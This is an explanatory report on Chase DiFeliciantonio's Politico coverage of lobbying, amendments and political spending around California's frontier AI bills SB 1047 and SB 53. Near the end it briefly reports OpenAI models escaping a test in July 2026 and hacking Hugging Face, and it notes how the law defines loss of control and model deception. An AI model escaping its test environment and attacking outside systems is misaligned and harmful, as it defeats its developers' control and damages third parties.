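# Chase DiFeliciantonio's reporting on tech lobbying and money around California's AI bills

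## The reporter, the Sacramento beat and the defeat of SB 1047

Chase DiFeliciantonio is a San Francisco journalist who joined Politico in February 2025 to report on artificial intelligence policy in California. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. Its legislature has twice passed safety rules for developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, narrower one, SB 53, exactly a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills, and companies, investors and trade groups lobbied on each. In *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI*, DiFeliciantonio (2025) reconstructed the negotiations that led to SB 53 passing after the 2024 defeat.

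### From the Chronicle to California Decoded

DiFeliciantonio covered legal and business news at the Daily Journal and the North Bay Business Journal before joining the San Francisco Chronicle in early 2020, according to Roush (2025), in *Politico hires DiFeliciantonio to cover AI policy in California*. At the Chronicle he wrote about business, labour and the city's recovery from the pandemic, and then about technology. His articles listed in Prowly's *Media Database*, a directory of journalists, include pieces on layoffs at Intuit, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, state guidelines for agencies that buy AI, and an antiquarian book fair.

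One story on that list, from around June 2024, is about SB 1047. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave heated warnings against AI regulation at an otherwise quiet Stanford event. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor on stage with him, asked about "troubling bills on our state Senate floor", which DiFeliciantonio read as a likely reference to Wiener's bill. His coverage of the industry's campaign therefore began some months before the veto. Andreessen's firm became one of the bill's loudest opponents, and Newsom later chose Li to help lead the experts who would advise him on what to do instead.

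At Politico, DiFeliciantonio writes for California Decoded, a daily technology policy newsletter that Politico previewed in March 2025. In a preview issue he introduced himself as "AI reporter extraordinaire Chase DiFeliciantonio (me)". Other reporters also write for the newsletter, so a scoop in it is not necessarily his. Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura (2025), for example, wrote the December 2025 issue *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over*. Emma Anderson edits the newsletter, as Roush (2025) reported in *Politico names Anderson its California tech editor*.

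### How a bill moves, and where lobbyists work on it

A California bill has to pass policy committees, an appropriations committee and a floor vote in both the Senate and the Assembly. If the second house changes the text, the first house votes again on the changes. The bill then goes to the governor. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was introduced on 7 February 2024 and completed this process in under eight months. The votes below come from the bill's entry on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

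| Stage | Date (2024) | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary | 2 April | 9–0 |
| Senate Governmental Organization | 23 April | 11–0 |
| Senate Appropriations | 16 May | 5–0 |
| Senate floor | 21 May | 32–1 |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 18 June | 8–0 |
| Assembly Judiciary | 2 July | 9–1 |
| Assembly Appropriations | 15 August | 11–3 |
| Assembly floor | 28 August | 48–16 |
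| Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 29 August | 30–9 |

Before a committee hearing, interest groups send letters stating their positions, which committee staff list in a written analysis for the members. A group can oppose a bill outright or register as "oppose unless amended", which means it will drop its opposition if the bill's author makes specific changes. The California Chamber of Commerce already opposed SB 1047 at the first hearing in April, arguing that the federal government should handle AI safety (CalChamber, 2024).

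Bills that would cost the state money usually go on the appropriations committee's suspense file, a holding list that the committee clears in a single sitting. SB 1047 went on the file in both houses and came off with amendments both times. Lobbyists know this stage well. In the same session, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. The Senate Appropriations Committee lowered the fines and raised the legal bar for imposing them, and according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, the amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations. Lowenthal shelved the bill and said afterwards that the tech lobby was confident in its relationships "at very specific pain points in the policy-making process".

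Lobbyists have to persuade more legislators before a floor vote, because every member of the house can vote. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent with a coalition of trade groups in late August, urged a "no" because "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, which left Wiener nothing to negotiate. Once a bill passes the floor, only the governor is left to persuade. Newsom had a month to decide, and KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied his office heavily.

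### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (train further for a new purpose). Developers would have had to test whether these models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, attack infrastructure or cause mass casualties, and to keep the ability to shut a model down completely. According to *What is California's SB-1047?* (2024), a blog summary drawn from the legislature's analyses, they would also have had to publish a redacted safety protocol and auditors' reports, file yearly compliance statements, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The bill would also have given legal protection to employees who reported dangerous models and required the state to plan a public computing cluster called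 CalCompute.

In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organisations that promote it alongside the legislator who writes it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with harms from AI. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill.

### The opposition and its case

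The large companies' trade groups opposed the bill from the moment Wiener unveiled it in February. Startups and their investors joined them around May, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described, and the fight became much louder. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator led the newer opposition with letters, podcasts and social media posts. Y Combinator circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Wiener answered both organisations on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied a month later that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI.

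Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) listed the US Chamber of Commerce and the Software and Information Industry Association among the opponents as well. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz each had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Lovely wrote in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Lovely is a fierce critic of the firm, but Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), published before DiFeliciantonio worked there, also mentioned opponents' lobbying firms whose principals had ties to Newsom.

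Much of the argument was about liability. An early version of the bill would have required developers to state under penalty of perjury, before training a model, whether it could have hazardous capabilities. Chris Lengerich, a startup founder, told Bloomberg Law that perjury makes sense for statements about the past. He said nobody could prove that their forecast of a new technology's risks would match the view of a judge and jury ten years later. This was a fair point, and Wiener eventually removed the perjury penalty. The Y Combinator letter went further, warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener disputed that, since the offence was lying to the state about a model's design or testing.

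Wiener answered concerns about startups by pointing to the bill's $100 million threshold, which almost none of them would reach. Opponents replied that the bill would hurt startups indirectly, through its effect on open models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and build on for free. A developer loses control of such a model once it is released, and Meta argued that companies would stop releasing them if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. At a Y Combinator event in July, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the bill to holding makers of electric motors responsible for illegal uses. "I would stop making electric motors," he said. The Chronicle covered the event in a story that GovTech republished without a byline as *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*

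Wiener amended the bill to address this. Developers would not have to be able to shut down copies of a model that had left their possession, and they would have less liability once someone else had substantially altered it. Whether these changes were enough depended on how Meta and a few others would behave under the remaining rules, which nobody found out because of the veto. Wiener also reminded the founders that people in tech had predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that it hadn't happened.

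The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters. Those protections had grown stronger in June, after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for such protections. SB 53 later included whistleblower rules.

Then there was Congress. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom and to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, and contacted other state lawmakers before a key vote. Rivas voted for the bill anyway. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and an ally of Newsom's, also came out against it. It would be a mistake to put that down to the industry alone: Politico reported that many people saw it as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who was expected to run against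 Pelosi's daughter for her seat. (Wiener won the seat in November 2026, The Information reported in *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.)

### How much the pressure mattered

The lobbying had its clearest effect on the August 2024 amendments. Besides the perjury penalty, Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers. Startups had attacked the division, and the AI company Anthropic had made its removal one of the conditions for supporting the bill. Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, at a time when the state had a huge budget deficit, so the cost of a new office may have influenced the decision as well as the complaints. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Most of the other opponents still opposed it.

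Lobbying's effect on the legislature is harder to judge. Noes in the Senate rose from one in May to nine in August, although the bill had become weaker. That is consistent with successful lobbying, but some of the nine may have missed the vote in May. By the end, more than 150 organisations and individuals had come out against the bill, and Pluribus News cited a tally from a Senate analysis in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. Such a count is a poor measure of strength of feeling, because signing a letter takes little effort. Both houses still passed the bill by a wide margin.

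The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying from January through June 2024. That sum covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, so the share spent on the bill is unknown. It also excludes August, when the Assembly passed the bill and the Senate took its final vote, and September, when Newsom was deciding. The newspaper also reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, who fought SB 1047, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall.

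The lobbying on SB 1047 probably firmed up a view Newsom already held. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested something similar to KQED. He said a governor who heard so many industry voices call the bill dangerous, and who couldn't judge the technology for himself, might find a veto the safer step. Newsom had been leaning against the bill for months. At a symposium in May he warned that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it over-regulated AI, and the head of the trade group Chamber of Progress predicted the veto before it came. Days before the veto, Newsom said SB 1047 was a rare kind of bill, where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. Taken literally, this means that access to the governor could decide the matter. But he did not always side with the industry. That same year he signed a law against addictive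 social media feeds for minors over the objections of Chamber of Progress.

Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but not perjury, startups or open models. On CalChamber's argument that AI safety belongs to Washington, he sided with Wiener and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

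Newsom's veto message fits oddly with the campaign that preceded it. Wiener had used the $100 million threshold to reassure startups, and Newsom made it a main ground for rejecting the bill. His reasoning implies a law that would also cover smaller developers, which is not what Y Combinator had been asking for. The mismatch doesn't prove that his real reasons were different, but it means the veto message can't show how much the lobbying mattered.

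Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who opposed SB 1047, told an audience in December 2024 that a venture capitalist has an obvious bias and should not drive a debate like this one, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation" (Fortune, 2024). An investor has good reason to exaggerate his own part, so this claim needs checking against evidence that doesn't come from him.

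A bill's drafts are the best check on claims about what a company got out of it. SB 1047 went through ten amended versions, each public and dated, so anyone can see when a clause was removed. The drafts don't show who asked for the change, so that information has to come from people who were present. Claims about money can be checked against lobbying disclosures, in which organisations report what they spent and which bills they worked on, and campaign-finance reports, including those of super PACs, the political committees that can raise and spend without limit. Lobbying disclosures seldom tie a sum to a single bill, as the Facebook and Google figure illustrates.

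## What insider accounts and bill texts show about SB 53

DiFeliciantonio's article on how SB 53 became law appeared on 4 October 2025, five days after Newsom signed the bill. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) quoted his description of "shifting political and business alliances, behind-the-scenes blow-ups and last-minute interventions". The newsletter of Project Liberty, a technology policy group, retold parts of the story, and an AI-generated abstract of the article also circulates, but both are second-hand accounts.

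### From the expert panel to the July draft

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a panel of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The panel was led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. In their final report, in June 2025, they favoured public disclosure of risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models. They warned against using a company's size to decide who must comply, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

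Wiener's SB 53 was already moving through the legislature in a more modest form when he added disclosure rules for the largest AI companies on 9 July. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the rules, which he based on the panel's "trust, but verify" approach. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 before this change, so that vote doesn't show how much support the disclosure rules had. Using the panel's report helped Wiener with the governor, because Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis and would have struggled to say the same of a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

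Wiener also treated the companies differently this time. In July he wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other firms asking for their input, according to Project Liberty. Politico's signing story, *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), also described him appealing directly to the major companies and working with Newsom's office. In late August, before the outcome was known, Wiener said he was negotiating with tech opponents. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported this two days before a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

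Political ambition gave both Newsom and Wiener reason to want a law. Politico called Newsom a likely presidential contender in 2028 and noted that signing could set him apart from President Trump, whose administration wanted faster AI development. Wiener had filed papers to run for Pelosi's seat in Congress. According to the abstract of DiFeliciantonio's article, these ambitions sped up the bill's timetable. That is hard to confirm, because SB 53 reached Newsom at the same point in the year as SB 1047 had.

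### What changed before the final vote

The bill reached its final form on 5 September, a week before the session ended. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

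"Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each developer, rather than the state, writes its safety standard, and the law penalises developers that fail to keep to their own.

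In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed how the bill had narrowed since the committee first passed it. The main changes were these:

| Provision | Version the committee first passed | Version of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
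| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney general could adjust the definition | Department of Technology advises the legislature each year |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |
| Critical safety incidents | Some counted without actual harm | Several of these count only if harm results |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
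| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Allowed if made in good faith and reasonable |
| Local rules on frontier models | Permitted | Barred |

According to the abstract of DiFeliciantonio's article, large companies and venture capital groups successfully lobbied to remove the audits and raise the revenue threshold. The bill's text confirms both changes. The committee said the changes as a whole were meant "to address opposition concerns", but it didn't say who had asked for which change.

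There is a little more evidence about the threshold. Gizmodo, drawing on Politico's reporting, wrote before Newsom signed the bill that the change was made partly at the tech industry's request. But "the tech industry" is too broad, because CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) jointly complained that the bill exempted smaller developers. They quoted the panel's warning about DeepSeek and asked for rules based on a model's risk rather than its maker's revenue. The higher threshold helped companies earning between $100 million and $500 million, which might include successful AI startups, but not Google or Meta, which earn far more. That fits the abstract's mention of venture capital groups, but it doesn't prove that they asked for the change.

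The audits mattered to every large developer. Wiener could not have dropped them to follow the panel, because they matched the panel's emphasis on independent evaluation, as the committee pointed out. Pressure from opponents is the most likely explanation, and the one the committee gave. Only the participants can say which opponents pressed hardest, and whether they did so through Wiener or the governor's office.

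### Anthropic's endorsement and the remaining opposition

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. It was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. The company said that it and other leading developers already did most of what SB 53 required, and that a law would stop them from cutting back on safety work to keep up with competitors.

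That argument is reasonable but also convenient for Anthropic, since a rule that matches what a company already does requires little change from it and binds its rivals. Anthropic was also involved before the bill's text was final. Its co-founder Jack Clark said after the signing that the company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table", and the San Francisco Public Press reported that it gave technical help. Anthropic's letter doesn't mention the audits, so it is unclear from the letter whether the company wanted them kept or removed.

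Supporters outnumbered opponents on the committee's list of positions for SB 53, whereas opponents had outnumbered supporters on the list for SB 1047. More than 50 organisations backed SB 53, including labour unions, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. The list names Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, three times under slightly different names. Five groups opposed the bill outright, including Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and the Insights Association were listed as "oppose unless amended". The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

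OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz are missing from the list. Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill. But CCIA and Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the large AI companies, attacked it and called for a veto, according to Tech Policy Press. A company can therefore look neutral while an association it funds fights a bill. The list doesn't show whether this is deliberate or only the result of an association with many members taking its own position.

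Venture firms worried that a restrictive law would stifle the next generation of AI companies, according to Project Liberty's account of the negotiations. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". This is a weak description of the final text, since most startups don't train models anywhere near the computing threshold, and those that do escape the heavier duties until their revenue passes $500 million. The firm had a better argument against fifty states each writing their own rules. It wanted Congress to set the terms for a national market and also raised constitutional objections to state AI laws, according to TechCrunch's *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*.

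The trade groups' joint letter also shows what they wanted but did not get in the 5 September text. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and a more flexible deadline for incident reports. They also asked Wiener to make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model once an unrelated company has substantially changed it, and they saw no need for whistleblower rules that applied to one industry.

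### OpenAI and the governor's office

On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom about *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter did not name SB 53. Lehane urged California to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from the bill's main requirements.

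The bill contains a similar but much narrower provision. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's requirements if it is at least as strict as SB 53 and addresses catastrophic risk. Joining the EU code would not count. OpenAI got part of what it wanted and welcomed the law, saying that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". The committee did not list this clause among the changes it attributed to the opposition, and it is unclear whether Lehane's letter influenced it.

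Lehane was less cautious about his influence. In May 2026, he described a strategy of "reverse federalism" in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026). With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade several large states to pass safety laws that the industry could accept, in effect building a national policy from them. He counted California and New York as successes and named Illinois as the next target. In comments that Encode (2026) reproduced, Lehane said OpenAI's lobbyists had done particularly well by working through the two states' governors, because "the governor's offices end up being where the proverbial buck stops". He said Newsom and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, were sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would cost their states some of the money from AI.

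Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered that his decisions on AI policy "are not engineered by any one stakeholder". Lehane had said only that OpenAI succeeded in shaping the law, which it could have done without being the only influence on it, so both statements may well be true.

There is good evidence that the governor's office helped write the final bill. When Newsom signed it, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation" (California Governor's Office, 2025). This supports Lehane's description of where the decisions happened, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's wishes decided them. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks corporate influence on government, has said that Lehane's team contributed to "the watering down" of the California and New York bills, but the amendments don't show who asked for them.

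Accounts like Lehane's and DiFeliciantonio's can add what the drafts leave out, including motives, what each side offered and when the talks nearly collapsed. But nearly everyone who took part has a stake in how the story is told. Lehane was about to try the same approach in Illinois, where a reputation for winning in California would help him. Newsom had good reason to avoid looking like a governor who takes instructions from OpenAI. A good reporter can compare several participants' memories, but those who agree may simply share an interest. The August letter is stronger evidence than the interview because Lehane wrote it before he knew what he could take credit for.

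### The subpoenas to Encode

Encode was also a sponsor of SB 53. While the bill was pending, OpenAI served subpoenas for documents on the group and on Calvin personally. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing the company over its plan to change its corporate structure. Calvin made the matter public on 10 October 2025, saying that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home and that OpenAI had asked for his private messages with California legislators. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He told Fortune he had waited to speak out because he did not want the dispute to overshadow the negotiations over SB 53.

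Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit, so OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk or other competitors. He said subpoenas to outside organisations were a normal part of litigation.

Kwon's reply explains why OpenAI would ask Encode about Musk. It explains less convincingly why OpenAI would ask for a lobbyist's correspondence with lawmakers about other matters, if the demand was as broad as Calvin described. OpenAI's intent is hard to prove either way, but Encode had three full-time staff, and answering a large company's lawyers takes time and money in the busiest weeks of the session. The subpoenas did not stop the bill, and nobody has connected them to any particular amendment.

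### A workable compromise or what the industry wanted

Shortly before signing the bill, Newsom said, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." Meta called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who had argued for a moratorium on state AI laws, praised SB 53 and a similar New York bill as "technically sophisticated". Parts of the law also went further than Europe's. Politico explained that the EU has companies send their safety plans to regulators in private, whereas California makes companies publish them. The law also lets the state enforce promises that were previously voluntary.

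Critics focused on the requirements that had been dropped. Edwards (2025) wrote in *California's newly signed AI law*, for Ars Technica, that Big Tech had received "exactly what it wanted", a law that requires disclosure but no actual safety testing. KQED's headline was *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wong (2025) reported in *State Yields on AI Laws* that activists told the Los Angeles Times that companies had weakened several of that year's AI bills by threatening to leave California.

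The whistleblower section drew some of the most specific criticism. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualified. The bill's protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something dangerous would have to rely on older, more general laws. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside auditors and "red-teamers", who deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses.

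The critics are right about enforcement. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and far less for a company the size of Google. The New York bill, as the legislature passed it, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. But "exactly what it wanted" is an overstatement, because the trade groups asked for further concessions, didn't get them and urged Newsom to veto the bill.

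The narrower definition of an incident soon mattered, when OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener said this was a mistake. The definitions suggest why, since loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only in limited circumstances, which exclude evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. Wiener had limited several kinds of incident to cases of actual harm in the same round of amendments that removed the audits.

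*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. That is fair if it refers to the company's August 2025 letter, but OpenAI never opposed the bill in public. Newsom went further in November, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), proposing baseline safety standards, a state power to shut down AI in an emergency and mandatory third-party oversight. His proposal revived the idea of outside checks on developers, which Wiener had removed from SB 53 fourteen months earlier.

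## What lobbying and campaign filings show about the money

DiFeliciantonio's account of SB 53 is about who persuaded whom, but Politico has also reported on tech companies' political spending. In January 2026 it reported that Meta and Google had set up California Leads, a committee to support candidates for the state legislature, as the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) recalled. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) summarised another Politico report, on two super PACs that Meta created. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's government, has since calculated most of the totals from public filings.

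### What a lobbying disclosure contains

Lobbying disclosures go to California's secretary of state every quarter. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), the state's official guide, includes a sample report from a "California Care Providers' Association". The report lists five bills and a regulation that the association lobbied on, and total payments of $116,556.96. It splits the total into pay for the association's own lobbyists, fees to lobbying firms, meals and gifts for officials, and other payments, such as for a mailing that asks people to call their legislators. The report doesn't split the total by bill or show whether the association supported or opposed any of them.

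State law does not require companies to break down their lobbying spending by bill, as The Almanac noted in August 2026. Companies also don't have to disclose which offices their lobbyists visited or which lobbyist worked on which bill, according to CalMatters. Some money appears twice in the filings, because a company reports what it pays a trade group to lobby and the trade group reports the same money when it spends it.

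The lobbying report for July to September, when the legislature holds its final votes and bills reach the governor, isn't due until 31 October. By then the governor has signed or vetoed the bills, so nobody can use the busiest quarter's figures before those decisions are made.

### Google's record quarter

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying from July to September 2024, the state's largest quarterly lobbying total in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). It had averaged about $261,000 a quarter over the previous two quarters. SB 1047's final votes and veto came in that quarter, so the money appears to have gone toward defeating the bill.

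Google's lobbying money went mostly to issues other than AI. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* traced $7 million of it to the trade group CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Both groups ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large platforms pay for journalism. Senator Steve Glazer, who wrote one of the bills, estimated that it would have raised $500 million a year for news outlets. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote the other, settled for a deal in which Google would put $55 million into a newsroom fund over five years.

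Subtracting the two payments leaves about $1 million for everything else, and Google had lobbied on more than 30 bills, including SB 1047. Wiener said that Google's lobbying on SB 1047 in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company fought the bill more online. Yet CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) later described roughly the same money as spent "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism". That description matches the bills listed in Google's filing, but it attributes far too much of the money to AI.

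CalMatters has also tried to measure whether lobbying works by comparing organisations' positions on bills with the bills' outcomes. Corporate lobbying succeeded about 60% of the time in the 2023–24 session, while two large unions succeeded nearly 70% of the time. But the method counts opposition as successful only if a bill fails in the legislature, so SB 1047's opponents count as having lost because the bill passed both houses.

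### The $39 million of 2025

AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters. The total covers lobbying, campaign contributions and behested payments, which are donations to a charity or public cause made at an official's request. CalMatters published figures for individual companies but not a total for each kind of spending. A dash means CalMatters gave no figure.

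| Company | Lobbying | Campaign contributions | Behested payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | at least $4.6 million | more than $25 million | $1,245,000 |
| Google | more than $3.5 million | $5 million (to California Leads) | $10,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 | – | – |
| Coinbase | $200,000 | $155,000 | $95,000 |
| Anthropic | more than $200,000 | – | – |
| OpenAI | more than $155,000 | – | – |

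These figures add up to roughly $30 million in campaign money, $9 million in lobbying and $1.35 million in behested payments. Most of the campaign money was for the following year, and none of that portion was spent on the fight over SB 53. Meta moved $20 million into its own committee in the summer of 2025, and California Leads still had more than $9.5 million in cash at the end of December.

Meta's committee could still have affected the fight, because legislators knew about it while the bill was before them. Catherine Bracy, founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators "see that war chest" and worry that a company will one day use it against them. This is plausible, but such influence would not appear in a filing.

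CalMatters ranked tech alongside oil and gas, historically one of the biggest spenders in Sacramento. The two industries spent almost the same amount in total, but oil and gas companies spent nearly $34 million on lobbying and only $5.3 million on campaigns. The tech companies spent about a quarter as much on lobbying.

Lobbying totals are a poor guide to who shaped SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic feature more than any other AI company in accounts of how the bill passed, yet together they reported about $355,000, less than a tenth of Meta's figure. Lehane's August letter to Newsom cost OpenAI almost nothing. If it helped to win the clause on federal standards, it had more effect on the bill than most of the spending in the table.

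Google made its one behested payment, of $10,000, in June 2025 at Wiener's request, a month before he expanded SB 53. The payment is weak evidence of influence, because it was small and trade groups that Google funds later opposed the bill. Meta's 34 payments are harder to dismiss, because they totaled over $1.2 million and some were at Newsom's request. His spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, said such donations "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making".

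Tech companies lobbied on data centres as well as frontier safety. They spent at least $2.5 million in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, and Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, counted the defeat of rules on data centres' energy use among their biggest wins. Data centre bills became a primary focus in the first half of 2026, when utilities, tech companies and their proxies spent millions, according to The Almanac. CalMatters reported that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, spent only about $60,000 against such bills.

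### Three other bills from 2025

When Newsom signed SB 53, he was also considering two bills on AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or confidants. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering the chatbots to children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. Senator Steve Padilla's milder SB 243 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from directing minors to sexual conduct.

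Lima-Strong (2025) reviewed state filings for the first half of 2025 in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 in lobbying, CCIA $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, $40,000. On the other side, Common Sense Media reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The industry groups spent about five times as much in total, though all of these figures also include lobbying on other bills.

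Spending on advertising was small by comparison, and small for a state of about 39 million people. The American Innovators Network spent just over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 Facebook and Instagram ads about California politics. More than two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, warning that it would "hurt classrooms". TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on ads against the bill.

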